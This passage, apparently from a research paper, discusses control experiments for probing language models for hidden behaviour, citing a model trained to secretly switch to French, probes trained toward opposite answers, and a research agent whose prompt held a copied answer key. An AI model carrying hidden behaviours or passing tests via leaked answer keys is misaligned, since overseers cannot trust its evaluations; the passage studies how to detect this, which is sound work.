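The most useful control is to run the same procedure where the knowledge or behaviour is known to be absent. The random BERT is such a control for facts, and unseen text is one for memorization. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained SAR on earlier versions of the French-switching model. The hit rate was at most 8% before the model had learned much of the behaviour and above 50% once it had mostly learned it. The fine-tuning data were the same throughout, so SAR wasn't simply repeating them. Their model with no hidden behaviour is a less clean control, because even before SAR training it described itself as thorough, the trait the judge looked for, on 55% of questions.

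Training a probe towards the opposite answer is a more informative control than using a random probe. Chen's random prefixes show that training made the difference, but not whether it uncovered an answer or created one. When Chen trained prefixes towards the opposite answer, they turned 31% to 40% of Qwen3.6's correct "invalid" answers into "valid". If training can produce either answer, getting one of them is poor evidence of what the model would have said without the probe.

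New test questions are necessary, but they are not enough on their own. They can expose a copied answer key like the one in the research agent's prompt, but not a tendency to favour a common answer, because that tendency also helps on new questions. To detect it, a tester has to balance the answers so that always giving the same one scores no better than chance, or compare the results with those of a model given only the training answers. Claims about conduct also require runs in which the model acts without first stating a choice, and a separate count of the runs in which it never reaches the decision.
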